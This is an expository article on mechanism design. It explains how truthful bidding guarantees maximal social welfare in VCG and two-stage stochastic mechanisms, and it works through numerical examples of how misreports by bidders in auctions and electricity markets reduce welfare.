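# Social welfare under truthful bidding in multi-stage mechanisms, and what happens to it when bidders misreport

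## Social welfare, truthful bids and the single-stage case

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies the rules of auctions, markets and public decisions in which the participants know things the organiser does not. A mechanism is a set of such rules, which determines what happens and who pays what for every possible set of bids the participants submit. Leonid Hurwicz gave the first formal definition in 1960, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize.

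Some mechanisms, such as sealed-bid auctions, settle everything at once. Others work in stages. For example, the operator of an electricity market may schedule power plants a day ahead and correct the schedule when demand differs from what was expected. In both cases, the organiser often wants the outcome with the greatest total value to everyone, but has only the bids to go by. Economists have a fairly complete understanding of when bids are reliable in a single-stage mechanism, and the theory of multi-stage mechanisms builds on it.

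### Types, values and reports

In the standard model, presented here roughly as in *Computational Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2008), each bidder $i$ has private information, called her *type* $\theta_i$, which determines her value $v_i(a;\theta_i)$, in money, for each outcome $a$. If she pays $p_i$, her utility is $v_i(a;\theta_i)-p_i$. This form, called quasilinear, assumes that bidders never run short of cash and are indifferent between a gamble over payments and its average. The model also assumes *private values*, meaning that an outcome's value to a bidder depends only on her own type. This assumption fails for an oil field if its value to one company depends on what a rival's geologists have found.

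*Social welfare* is the sum of all participants' true values for the outcome, minus the cost of producing it. Payments between participants cancel out, since the seller receives whatever the buyer pays.

A bidder's *report*, or bid, $\hat\theta_i$ is what she tells the organiser about her type, whether true or false. The *decision rule* $g$ assigns an outcome to every set of reports, and the *payment rule* $p$ assigns the payments.

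### One decision rule, two payment rules

Suppose a seller has one item that is worth nothing to her. Anna values it at 100 and Ben at 70. The decision rule gives the item to the highest bidder. If both bid truthfully, Anna gets it and welfare is 100, the highest possible. The price only determines how that 100 is divided between Anna and the seller. If Anna pays 70, for example, the seller gains 70 and Anna gains 30.

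The price does, however, strongly affect what Anna bids. If the winner pays her own bid, Anna gains nothing by bidding her true value of 100, while a bid of 71 would win and leave her 29. She does not know Ben's value, so she has to guess. If she guesses too low and bids 60, Ben wins with his truthful bid of 70, and welfare drops from 100 to 70.

In a second-price auction, the winner instead pays the highest losing bid. Vickrey (1961) proposed this rule in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* and gave the argument for it. If Anna bids below her value, she pays no less when she wins, and she may lose the item when she could have bought it for less than her value. If she bids above her value, she wins in some extra cases, but in those cases the price exceeds her value. So she may as well bid 100, whatever she expects Ben to bid.

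Optimality under truthful bidding is therefore a property of the decision rule alone. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, separates the two conditions. If $g$ picks the outcome with the highest total value, and $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the types of everyone except $i$, then it follows immediately that

$$\theta_i \in \arg\max_{\hat\theta_i} \sum_j v_j\big(g(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_j\big).$$

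In words, a true report is best for society. No payment occurs in the formula. Whether a true report is also best for the bidder is a different condition, and here the payment does occur:

$$\theta_i \in \arg\max_{\hat\theta_i}\; v_i\big(g(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i});\theta_i\big)-p_i(\hat\theta_i,\theta_{-i}).$$

False bids need not reduce social welfare. Vickrey studied an auction in which the winner pays her own bid and all $N$ bidders' values come from the same uniform distribution starting at zero. In equilibrium, each bidder bids the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of her value. With two bidders, Anna and Ben bid half their values, 50 and 35, and Anna still gets the item. Vickrey also found that when the bidders' values come from different distributions, the item can go to the bidder who values it less.

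### Three claims about welfare

People who call a mechanism "welfare-maximising" may mean any of three things, and each promises more than the last about the welfare that participants actually end up with:

1. Welfare is maximal if everyone bids truthfully.
2. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing her own report while the others stay truthful.
3. Welfare is high in every equilibrium, including those in which bids are false.

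When the winner pays her own bid, high welfare is guaranteed only if the bids are truthful. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is an equilibrium, but not every equilibrium has high welfare. For example, if Ben bids 150 and Anna bids 0, Ben gets the item for free, Anna could win it only by paying 150, and welfare stays at 70.

The items on the list do not follow a strict logical order. Vickrey's symmetric bidders reach maximal welfare in an equilibrium where none of them bids truthfully, so a good equilibrium outcome does not require truthful bids. Finding a mechanism whose equilibria are *all* optimal is the subject of a separate field, implementation theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Eric Maskin with the first general solution to this problem, in 1977.

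### Kinds of truthfulness, and two further requirements

Calling a mechanism *incentive compatible* means that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but the word says little until one adds which kind of equilibrium.

A mechanism is *dominant-strategy truthful* if reporting truthfully is each bidder's best reply whatever the others do. The second-price auction is the usual example. A mechanism is *ex post truthful* if reporting truthfully is each bidder's best reply whatever the others' types are, provided the others report truthfully. With private values and a single round of reports, the two conditions are equivalent, because any report another bidder might make is the truthful report of some type that bidder could have had.

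When bidders can watch one another over several rounds, honest bidding can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy. Parkes gives the example of an ascending auction that allows jump bids, in which one bidder values the item at 20 and a rival values it at 15. Bidding up in small steps and stopping at one's value is a best reply if the rival does the same. But if the rival irrationally plans to bid 10,000 as soon as the price reaches 10, the first bidder loses by bidding in small steps and would have done better to open with 16.

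*Bayesian truthful* is weaker again. It requires truth to be a best reply on average over the others' types, provided they report truthfully. For example, take Vickrey's symmetric auction with two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 100, and let the auctioneer halve every report before applying the pay-your-bid rule. A bidder with value $v$ who reports $r$ wins with probability $r/100$ and then pays $r/2$. Her expected gain is $(r/100)(v-r/2)$, which is largest at $r=v$. Truth is not the best reply in every case. If Anna learned that Ben had reported 70, she would report 71 and pay 35.50 rather than the 50 she would pay by reporting truthfully. The equilibrium also depends on both bidders holding the same, correct beliefs about the distribution of values.

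Organisers usually also want *voluntary participation*, which means that no truthful bidder is worse off for taking part. In the second-price auction this holds in every outcome, since losers pay nothing and the winner pays no more than her bid. If each bidder paid an entry fee of 5 and had an expected gain of 10 before the fee, it would hold only in expectation, because every loser would still pay the 5. Parkes regards the every-outcome version as the usual standard.

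*Budget balance* means that the payments among the participants sum to zero. In the sale to Anna the seller keeps the 70, so the budget balances. Parkes's counterexample is a group of friends who use a second-price auction to decide who gets their shared car for the evening. There is no seller to receive the winner's payment, and handing it back can spoil the incentive to be honest. This conflict between budget balance and honest bidding is fundamental in the theory.

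### The revelation principle

The auction with halved reports illustrates the revelation principle. For every equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism, in which bidders just report their types, with the same outcomes. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the same kind in that direct mechanism.

To prove this, suppose that in the original equilibrium a bidder of type $t$ sends the message $m(t)$. The organiser of the new mechanism asks for types and, when a bidder reports $t'$, applies the old rules to the message $m(t')$. If a bidder of type $t$ could gain by reporting $t'$, she could already have gained by sending $m(t')$ in the old mechanism, so the old strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

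The revelation principle is mainly useful for proving impossibility. If no truthful direct mechanism achieves some goal in equilibrium, no other mechanism does either. It is easy to read too much into this result. Parkes points out that the difficulty lies in getting a desired outcome in *any* equilibrium, since making that equilibrium truthful is then easy.

The principle also assumes that the organiser sticks to the announced rules. In the Bayesian version, she must also know the distribution of types, since halving the reports is right for two bidders with uniform values and wrong for most other cases. The argument ignores the time and effort that communication and computation take. It also covers only one chosen equilibrium. The new mechanism may have others with worse outcomes, and the proof doesn't rule out bidders playing those. Roger Myerson later extended the principle to mechanisms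 with several stages and to participants who take hidden actions.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

Before 1970, economists generally doubted that any scheme could get people to reveal how much they valued a public good, such as a drainage system. Each person has a reason to pretend not to want it and let the others pay. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes a similar problem in firms, where a company head coordinates divisions using messages from their managers, and a manager may raise his own division's profit by sending false ones. Edward Clarke, in 1971, and Groves found payments that remove the motive to lie, and Vickrey's auction is a special case of their schemes.

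Let $c(a)$ be the cost of outcome $a$. The organiser chooses the outcome $g(\hat\theta)$ that maximises reported welfare, $\sum_i v_i(a;\hat\theta_i)-c(a)$. Write $W_{-i}(a)=\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(a;\hat\theta_j)-c(a)$ for the part of it that does not come from bidder $i$. A *Groves payment* has the form

$$p_i = h_i(\hat\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}\big(g(\hat\theta)\big),$$

where $h_i$ may be any function of the other bidders' reports. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism uses one particular function, $h_i=\max_a W_{-i}(a)$, the best the others could do if $i$ were absent. Bidder $i$ then pays the welfare that her presence costs the others, her *externality*.

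To see that truth is dominant, fix the others' reports, true or not. Bidder $i$'s utility is

$$v_i\big(g(\hat\theta);\theta_i\big)+W_{-i}\big(g(\hat\theta)\big)-h_i(\hat\theta_{-i}).$$

Her report has no effect on the last term, and it affects the first two only through the outcome. So she wants the outcome $a$ that maximises $v_i(a;\theta_i)+W_{-i}(a)$. If she reports $\theta_i$ truthfully, the organiser maximises this same sum, so no other report can get her a better result.

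With a single item, the formula reduces to the second-price auction. Without Anna, Ben would have had 70, and with her he has nothing, so she pays 70. Now suppose there are two items, X and Y. Anna values X at 10, Y at 6 and the pair at 13, while Ben values X at 7, Y at 8 and the pair at 12. Welfare is highest, at 18, when Anna gets X and Ben gets Y. The two-item formulas in Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* give what Anna would pay for each bundle she might receive.

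| Anna receives | Price (Ben's loss) | Her value | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 12 − 8 = 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Y | 12 − 7 = 5 | 6 | 1 |
| both | 12 | 13 | 1 |

The prices Anna faces depend only on Ben's report, so she effectively chooses from a fixed price list, and reporting truthfully gets her the option on it that is best for her.

The same formula covers public projects. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 50, 40 and 30 to three residents. The bridge would not be worth building for any two of them alone, so the payments are 100 − 70 = 30, 100 − 80 = 20 and 100 − 90 = 10. Each resident gains 20, which equals the gain to society, 120 − 100. The payments add up to 60, leaving 40 of the cost uncovered. In general, if the others are truthful too, a truthful bidder's VCG utility is the maximal welfare with her minus the maximal welfare without her, so she is willing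 to take part as long as her presence does not lower maximal welfare.

The proof covers only one bidder changing her report alone. Ausubel and Milgrom construct a case in which two bidders who would lose if they bid truthfully can both overbid and win at a price of zero. The proof also requires utility to be linear in money. For unrestricted preferences over three or more outcomes, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the only rule that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy is dictatorship, under which one preselected person always gets her favourite outcome.

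### Why there is no other payment rule

For most purposes, no payment rule keeps both efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness while avoiding problems such as the deficit in the bridge budget.

The one-item case shows why. Fix Ben's report at 70 and let Anna's value be any number from 0 to 100. Efficiency requires that she win whenever her value is above 70. Her payment can depend only on whether she wins, since otherwise she would choose the report that gave the same result for the lowest payment. Let $q$ be the extra amount she pays for winning. If $q$ were 80 and her value were 75, she would report less than 70 in order to lose. If $q$ were 60 and her value were 65, she would report 71 in order to win. Only $q=70$ works. The auctioneer can also add a sum that Anna pays or receives whether or not she wins. This sum, which may depend on Ben's report, is the function $h_i$ again.

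Green and Laffont (1977) proved the general result in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*. They showed that efficient mechanisms with dominant strategies are Groves mechanisms, but their proof relied on a very large set of possible valuations. Holmström showed that much smaller sets are enough if they are *smoothly connected*, which means roughly that one can deform any valuation in the set into any other along a differentiable path without leaving the set. Every convex set of valuations is smoothly connected.

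His proof writes an arbitrary payment as a Groves payment plus a remainder that might depend on the bidder's own report. At every point as her type moves along such a path, telling the truth must maximise both social welfare and social welfare adjusted by the remainder. Both have zero slope at the truth, so the remainder also has zero slope all along the path and is therefore constant. Most of the proof is spent showing that the remainder is smooth enough to have a slope. *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, proves uniqueness differently, by linking any two outcomes through a chain in which neighbouring outcomes belong to almost identical types.

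Without the condition on the set of valuations, payments outside the Groves family can also induce truthful bidding. If the auctioneer knows that Anna's value is either 20 or 100, she can charge Anna 90 for the item, and truth is still Anna's best reply to Ben's bid of 70. Holmström also built an example with a continuous range of types in which a single kink in the valuations allows such payments. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) systematically studies type spaces with gaps and derives the efficient mechanism that earns the most revenue on them, using prices more general than those of Groves.

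Holmström thought of his theorem as bad news, because Groves payments need not sum to zero and restricting the valuations usually does not help. A designer who insists on efficiency and dominant-strategy truthfulness can choose only $h_i$. Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, extends the uniqueness result to mechanisms that run over many periods while types change, with ex post truthfulness in each period replacing dominance.

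## What the welfare guarantee says in several stages, and what false reports cost

In the VCG mechanism, each bidder reports her value, so she must know it. But organisers often have to commit themselves before bidders know their values. For example, a grid operator must decide today whether a slow power plant will run tomorrow. A factory manager may not yet know how much it would cost his firm to cut its power use tomorrow, so today he can only report the odds of different costs. The operator therefore relies on two sets of reports, odds today and costs tomorrow, and either may be false.

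### The two-stage model

Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022), in *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, model this situation in four steps:

1. Each bidder $i$ knows only her *type distribution* $q_i$, the probabilities of the various types $\theta_i$ she may turn out to have. She reports a distribution $\hat q_i$.
2. The organiser applies a first-stage decision rule $g_1$ and takes the decision $x=g_1(\hat q)$.
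3. Each bidder learns her type $\theta_i$, which chance draws from $q_i$ independently of the other bidders' types. She reports $\hat\theta_i$.
4. The organiser applies a second-stage rule $g_2$ and takes a *recourse action* $y=g_2(\hat q,\hat\theta)$, a correction of the first decision that usually costs something.

Bidder $i$ ends up with the value $v_i(x,y;\theta_i)$, and the organiser bears the cost $c(x,y)$. If all reports are true, expected welfare is

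$$W(q;g_1,g_2)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_i v_i\big(g_1(q),g_2(q,\theta);\theta_i\big)-c\big(g_1(q),g_2(q,\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The organiser chooses the two rules together, as the pair $(g_1^*,g_2^*)$ that makes $W$ as large as possible for every $q$. In practice she can work backwards. For each first decision and each set of types she finds the best recourse action, and then she picks the first decision with the highest expected welfare, given that she will respond in the best way:

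$$\max_x\;\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\max_y\Big(\sum_i v_i(x,y;\theta_i)-c(x,y)\Big)\Big].$$

Ieong, So and Sundararajan (2007) introduced the single-round version of this model in *Stochastic Mechanism Design*, and Satchidanandan and Dahleh extended it so that the same bidders play every day with newly drawn types. In one example from the 2007 paper, a provider can build the links of a network early and cheaply, or later at a higher price, once customers know what the service is worth to them. Operations researchers had studied such problems since the 1950s, but Ieong, Sundararajan and So point out in *Mechanism Design for Stochastic Optimization Problems* that the algorithms generally take the probabilities as known. In this model, only the bidders know them.

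The uncertainty can also come from outside the bidders. Dahlin and Jain (2018), in *A Two Stage Stochastic Mechanism for Selling Random Power*, study a wind farm that sells power to utilities a day ahead. The utilities know their own types from the start, but nobody can predict the wind. If it falls short, the recourse action is to cut off the buyers who reported the smallest losses from going without power.

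### The guarantee and what it takes for granted

If every report is true, the organiser takes the decisions $g_1^*(q)$ and $g_2^*(q,\theta)$, and by the choice of these rules

$$W(q;g_1^*,g_2^*)\;\ge\;W(q;g_1,g_2)\quad\text{for every other pair of rules } (g_1,g_2).$$

That completes the proof. Satchidanandan and Dahleh take pages to show that bidders will want to tell the truth, but they cover this step in one sentence, calling it "a straightforward consequence" of the rules being optimal. As in the single-stage case, the proof doesn't involve payments.

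The welfare guarantee requires true reports at both stages. It also requires the organiser to have a correct model, with the right cost function, the right link between types and values, and the right assumption about whether types are independent. She must also find the maximum, which may be hard. A fast algorithm solves the network problem studied by Ieong and colleagues when customers know their values from the start, but they showed that the problem becomes #P-hard with two stages. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large class of combinatorial puzzles. They therefore use an approximation based on random samples. Singhal, Mitridati and Romao (2026), in *Truthful Production Uncertainty in Electricity Markets*, likewise average over 1,000 sampled scenarios instead of computing the exact expectation.

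### A factory and a slow power plant

Demand response means paying customers to use less power when it is scarce. *A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2022) models a market in which the operator schedules a generator a day ahead and can buy from a fast reserve at the last minute, while customers' cost of cutting back changes from day to day.

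Suppose there is one of each, and tomorrow the grid will be one unit of power short. The operator can book the slow plant today for 60, buy the unit on the spot market tomorrow for 120, or have the factory use one unit less. With probability $p$ the factory will have little work and the cut will cost the firm 20. Otherwise the cut will cost 200. The manager knows $p$ today and learns the actual cost tomorrow. Since the operator has to cover the shortage, maximising welfare means minimising total cost.

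If she books the plant, the total is 60 and nothing remains to be done. If she does not, she will call on the factory when the cut costs 20, and buy spot power when it costs 200. Her expected cost is then

$$20p+120(1-p)=120-100p,$$

which is below 60 when $p$ is above 0.6. So the optimal rule is to book the plant when $p$ is below 0.6.

"Maximal welfare" here means the best that anyone could do with the same information at the same time. With $p=0.5$, the optimal plan costs 60. An operator who could see a day ahead would book the plant only before days when the cut costs 200 and would pay 40 on average, but the guarantee doesn't cover that. It also doesn't ensure a good result every day. With $p=0.8$, the optimal plan costs 40 on average, but on one day in five it costs 120, twice the price of the plant.

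Even when all reports are true, an operator with a wrong model can choose the more expensive option. Suppose $p=0.5$ and the spot price is 80 on half of all days and 160 on the others, so it still averages 120. An operator who treats the spot price as unrelated to the factory's workload expects a cost of 70 without the plant, so it books the plant for 60. But if the spot price is 80 on exactly the days when the factory is busy, not booking would have cost only $0.5\times20+0.5\times80=50$.

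### Why the stages need a joint plan

Suppose the operator minimises the cost of each stage separately. Booking costs 60 today and not booking costs nothing, so she never books. Tomorrow she chooses the lowest-cost option still available. Given true reports, each decision is optimal for its own stage, but with $p=0.2$ the expected total cost is 100, whereas booking would have kept it to 60.

Actual day-ahead markets are less short-sighted than this because they have to cover forecast demand. But they usually do so in *merit order*, taking the cheapest plants first, without accounting for how that choice affects costs on the day of delivery. Morales and Pineda (2015), in *On the Inefficiency of the Merit Order in Forward Electricity Markets*, point out that even with truthful bids such a market maximises welfare only for its own stage, because it may leave out flexible plants that the operator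 will need later.

A small example with the types of plant they consider shows how. Demand is two units. A wind farm will produce either zero or two units with equal probability, and the market schedules it at its average of one. An inflexible plant offers the other unit at 30. A flexible plant offers it at 35 and can adjust on the day, charging 40 for each extra unit and refunding 30 for each unit it doesn't have to produce. The merit order selects the inflexible plant. The operator then buys an extra unit for 40 on windless days and wastes one unit of wind power on windy days, so the expected total cost is $30+20=50$. Scheduling the flexible plant instead lowers the expected cost to $35+20-15=40$.

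Morales and Pineda derive the conditions under which the cheapest joint plan violates the merit order. They treat a market run on such a plan as an ideal benchmark rather than a ready proposal, partly because somebody has to choose the probabilities for the wind, and that choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### What each lie costs

In the factory example, the operator follows the optimal joint rule and believes whatever the manager tells her. The first two rows of the table give expected costs, and the other three give the cost on a particular day, after she has decided not to book the plant.

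| Truth | Report | What the operator does | Cost | Cost with a true report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.5$ | 0.8 | does not book the plant | 70 | 60 |
| $p=0.8$ | 0.5 | books the plant | 60 | 40 |
| cut costs 20 | 119 | calls on the factory | 20 | 20 |
| cut costs 20 | 200 | buys spot power | 120 | 20 |
| cut costs 200 | 20 | calls on the factory | 200 | 120 |

A false probability causes a loss only if it lies on the other side of 0.6 from the true probability $p$. The loss is then $100\,|p-0.6|$, which depends on $p$ and not on the size of the lie. For example, reporting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 causes no loss, but reporting 0.99 when it is 0.59 causes a loss of 1.

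The report of 119 also leaves welfare unchanged, because the factory is still cheaper than spot power. If the operator pays the firm whatever cost the manager reports, this lie only moves 99 from her to the firm. But the manager has to know the spot price. If he thinks it is 210 and reports 200, the operator buys spot power and 100 is wasted.

Even the report of 119 is harmful if the manager makes it a day earlier. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and the manager reports today that the low cost will be 119. Not booking the plant today then appears to cost $0.8\times119+0.2\times120=119.2$, so the operator books it and the total is 60 instead of 40.

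Lies at the two stages can also partly offset each other. Suppose again that $p$ is 0.8. If the manager reports this truthfully but then claims a cost of 200 every day, the operator never books and always buys spot power at 120. That is 80 more than the optimum. If he had lied on the first day too and reported $p=0$, she would have booked the plant, and the loss would have been only 20.

Satchidanandan, Roozbehani and Dahleh describe another opportunity for false reports. The operator can measure how much power a customer uses, but not how much it would have used otherwise. A customer that overstates its normal consumption can therefore appear to cut back without doing so.

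### Why the manager would claim 0.8

Suppose the operator pays the firm 60 whenever she calls on the factory, and nothing otherwise. The firm then makes a profit of 40 on each quiet-day call, when the cut costs 20. On the day itself the manager has no reason to lie, since he wants the call when the cut costs 20 and doesn't want it when the cut costs 200.

The day before, he does have a reason to misreport. If $p$ is 0.5 and he says so, the operator books the plant and the firm earns nothing. If he claims 0.8, she does not book, and the firm can expect to earn $0.5\times40=20$. The operator then expects to pay $0.5\times60+0.5\times120=90$ instead of 60. The firm gains 20 and she loses 30, so welfare falls by 10, as the first row of the table shows.

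The same reasoning applies whenever $p$ is above zero. Even at $p=0.1$, claiming 0.8 earns the firm an expected 4, although it raises the total cost from 60 to 110. So managers of all types will claim more than 0.6, and the operator learns nothing from their reports. If she believes them, she never books the plant, just as when she minimised the cost of each stage separately.

Singhal and colleagues see the same motive among wind and solar producers. These producers have an incentive to understate their uncertainty, because an efficient schedule is more likely to leave out a producer whose output is very uncertain. Current day-ahead markets avoid the problem only by asking for a single production figure and no probabilities.

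Satchidanandan and Dahleh mention a British trial that paid customers a fixed rate, like the 60, for each unit of power they saved. In their simulation, even the best fixed rate led to higher total costs than the optimal decisions based on true reports. The operator would also need to know customers' private type distributions to find that rate.

On any one day, the operator can't tell a false report of 0.8 from bad luck, but over many days she can compare the report with the firm's record. Other payments remove the motive to lie by making the firm's gain equal to the total gain for everyone.

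### A limit on the loss when reports are nearly true

If reports are only slightly wrong, the loss is small too. Take a single decision first, with $n$ bidders and a known cost, and suppose each reported value function is within $e$ of the true one for every outcome. Write $W(a)$ for the true welfare of outcome $a$ and $\hat W(a)$ for its reported welfare. The two differ by at most $ne$. Let $a^*$ be the outcome that is truly best and $\hat a$ the one the organiser picks. Then

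$$W(a^*)-W(\hat a)=\big[W(a^*)-\hat W(a^*)\big]+\big[\hat W(a^*)-\hat W(\hat a)\big]+\big[\hat W(\hat a)-W(\hat a)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are each at most $ne$. The middle one cannot be positive, because the organiser chose $\hat a$ to maximise reported welfare. So the loss is at most $2ne$.

The loss can be this large. Suppose three residents each value a bridge at a northern site at 50 and one at a southern site at 40. If each reports 45 for both, the organiser may choose the southern site, and the loss is 30, which is $2\times3\times5$.

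*Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) proves a slightly finer version of the bound that depends only on the errors at the two outcomes $a^*$ and $\hat a$. In its auction, an algorithm predicts what bidders would pay for bundles they haven't been asked about. The bound covers prediction errors as well as false reports.

The same argument applies to the second stage of the two-stage model, with the first decision held fixed. It needs a small adjustment when a bidder reports a false type distribution, because the report distorts more than that bidder's own expected value. For example, when the manager exaggerates $p$, the operator also underestimates how often she will need spot power. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which the false distributions change the expected welfare of any complete plan for both stages. If the later reports are true, the loss is at most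 $2D$, by the same three brackets.

The limit is even tighter for the factory, because booking costs 60 whatever the manager reports. A false report distorts only the expected cost of not booking, by $100\,|\hat p-p|$, and the loss cannot exceed this amount. So reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 could cost at most 30, and it actually costs 10.

### Bidders who are unsure of their own values

The bound is useful only if something keeps the errors small. Errors might be small when bidders know their own values fairly well and don't want to deceive. In *Knightian Robustness of Single-Parameter Domains*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) study bidders who know only that their value lies in some range of width $\delta$. They show that when a single number describes a bidder's type, as with a bridge that is either built or not, a VCG bidder has no reason to report a number outside her range. Reporting the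 nearest end of the range instead never does worse and sometimes does better. The error is therefore at most $\delta$, and the welfare loss at most $2n\delta$.

With several goods for sale, this reasoning can break down. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Analysis of the VCG Mechanism in Unrestricted Combinatorial Auctions*, construct an auction of $m$ goods in which a bidder knows only that every bundle is worth about the same amount to her, give or take $\delta/2$. She lists the bundles from smallest to largest and reports $\delta$ more for each than for the one before. Each increase is defensible because the next bundle might be worth $\delta$ more to her than the last. No other report does at least as well in every case she considers possible and better in some. But the increases add up over $2^m-1$ bundles, and she wins all the goods from a rival who values them far more. The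 loss in social welfare is at least $(2^m-3)\delta$. With ten goods and only two bidders, that is 1,021 times the uncertainty about any one bundle.

The result depends on how bidders choose among the reports they can defend. Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014), in *Knightian Robustness from Regret Minimization*, assume instead that each bidder picks the report that minimizes her regret, meaning the most she could later find she had missed out on. Her reports can still fall outside her range, but only slightly where that affects the allocation. The loss is then at most $2\delta$ times the number of bidders or the number of goods, whichever is smaller. With two bidders and ten goods, the loss is at most $4\delta$.

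### Lies without a limit

If nothing limits the error, one false report can destroy almost all the welfare. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) gives the example of a second-price auction in which one bidder values the item at 1 and the other values it at a large $B$. If the first bids $B+1$ and wins, welfare is 1 instead of $B$, so only a fraction $1/B$ survives. The general bound still holds, but with an error of $B$ and two bidders it allows a loss of $4B$, which is more than the maximum possible welfare of $B$.

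This is even an equilibrium if the second bidder bids 0, as with Ben's bid of 150 against Anna's 0. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) describes the problem as well known and notes that earlier papers had made it standard to assume that bidders don't bid above their values.

In the factory example, the spot market limits the loss when the manager exaggerates the cost of a power cut. However much he exaggerates, the operator can always buy the unit for 120, so on a quiet day she wastes at most 100. The loss has no such limit when he understates the cost. If a cut would ruin a furnace worth 10,000 and he reports a cost of 20, the operator calls on the factory instead of buying the unit for 120, and the loss is 9,880.

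## Why stages that are truthful one by one can fail together

Running a second-price auction at every stage can fail to prevent false reports, even though each auction is dominant-strategy truthful on its own. A bid in one stage can change the rivals and prices a bidder meets later, and the price in the current auction doesn't account for that effect.

### A queue with an auction every week

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) starts with a queue for a facility that can complete one task per period. Each bidder has one task, whose value doesn't change while it waits, and waiting matters only because later gains are discounted.

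Suppose the facility is a repair shop that serves one customer a week, and a gain next week counts for 0.9 of the same gain this week. Anna's repair is worth 10, Ben's 8 and Carla's 5. Welfare is highest if the shop serves them in that order:

$$10+0.9\times8+0.81\times5=21.25.$$

The shop holds a second-price auction every week. If everyone bids truthfully, Anna wins in the first week, pays 8 and gains 2. If she instead bids zero until the others have gone, Ben gets the first week, Carla the second, and Anna the third for nothing. Her gain is then $0.81\times10=8.1$, and welfare falls to

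$$8+0.9\times5+0.81\times10=20.6.$$

Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding assumes that a losing bidder gets nothing. If Anna loses, she only has to wait, which reduces her value by about a tenth each week, while the price drops from 8 to 5 to zero as her rivals leave.

Ben and Carla can work this out too, and if all three bid strategically, the order is efficient again. Bergemann and Välimäki show this for ascending auctions in their *Supplement to "The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism"* (2010), working backwards from the end. Once only Ben and Carla are left, Carla knows that if she loses she will have the shop to herself next week. That is worth $0.9\times5=4.5$ to her now, so she bids no more than 0.5, and Ben wins at that price. In the first week, Ben therefore expects $0.9\times(8-0.5)=6.75$ if he loses to Anna, so he drops out at $8-6.75=1.25$. By the same reasoning, Anna would go up to 1.45,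 so she wins and pays 1.25, which is exactly the value the other two lose by waiting while she has her turn. Welfare is 21.25 again, even though nobody has bid their true value.

This result can fail when one bidder has a new task every period, as another example from the supplement shows. Suppose Anna has a new repair worth 10 every week, for ever, and Ben has a single repair worth 8. Always serving Anna produces 100 in total, while serving Ben first produces 98. But to keep outbidding Ben, Anna would have to pay 8 every week, leaving her 2 a week, or 20 in total. If she lets him win once, he leaves and she gets every later week for free, which is worth 90 to her. She would keep outbidding him only if each of her repairs were worth at least 80.

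### Lies about time

When Anna bids zero, she is in effect pretending that she has not arrived yet. In *Online Mechanisms*, Parkes (2007) includes a bidder's value, arrival time and departure time in her type, so she can misstate all three.

In his example, Jane sells ice cream and can make one cone an hour. Two buyers are there for both hours and value a cone at 100 and 80. A third comes only for the second hour and values it at 60. Jane runs a second-price auction each hour. If everyone bids truthfully, the 100 buyer wins the first cone, pays 80 and gains 20. If the 100 buyer waits until the second hour to bid, the 80 buyer gets the first cone for nothing and leaves, and the 100 buyer gets the second cone for 60. The 100 buyer can also get it for 60 by bidding 61 in both hours.

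Neither lie reduces welfare here, because both buyers still get a cone and neither minds when they get it. But the first buyer is taking a risk. If the newcomer valued a cone at 120, he would outbid her in the second hour. She would get nothing, and welfare would be 200 instead of 220.

A false departure time can do more damage. Suppose the buyer with the value of 80 has to leave after the first hour and nobody else is coming. A seller who knows this serves him first and the patient buyer second, and welfare is 180. If the patient buyer fears late competition and claims she has to leave too, she gets the first cone as the higher bidder. He gets nothing, the second cone melts, and welfare is 100.

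Bidders cannot always lie about when they arrive or leave. Parkes assumes that they cannot claim to have arrived before they did, since until then they did not know their types or the mechanism. Claims to be staying late are sometimes not credible either. If it takes two hours to reach a theatre, nobody will believe after five o'clock that a buyer wants a ticket for seven. If every buyer can use the item only in the hour she arrives, later prices are irrelevant to her and truthful bidding is again a dominant strategy.

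### Lies that use what earlier decisions revealed

In the auction with halved reports, reporting truthfully was Anna's best reply only on average over Ben's possible values, which are uniform between 0 and 100. Suppose an earlier decision depended on Ben's report, and Anna can tell from that decision that his value is at least 60. Anna's own value is 65. If she reports it truthfully, she wins one time in eight and her expected gain is about 4. If she reports 95, she wins seven times in eight at a price of 47.50, and her expected gain is about 15. If Ben's value is 90, the false report wins Anna the item even though she values it 25 less than he does.

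The organiser can try to keep earlier reports secret. In the survey *Dynamic Mechanism Design: An Introduction*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2017) observe that the less a bidder learns, the easier it is to keep her honest, and that a standard scheme for balancing the budget breaks down once bidders learn one another's types before they report. But a bidder always finds out what she received, and she may learn a good deal about the others from that alone.

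### Lies that pay only in combination

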